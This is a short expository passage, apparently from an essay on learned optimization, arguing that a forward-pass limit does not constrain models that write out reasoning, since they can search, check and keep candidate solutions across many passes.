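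A limit on what happens in one forward pass does not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues expected that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would make learned optimization easier, because it gives a model more time to compute. Fan says that recent reasoning models explore alternative lines of reasoning when they answer a question, and that further training builds the results into the weights. A model could retrieve a learned task in every forward pass and still search across hundreds of passes by writing down candidate solutions, checking each one and keeping the best.
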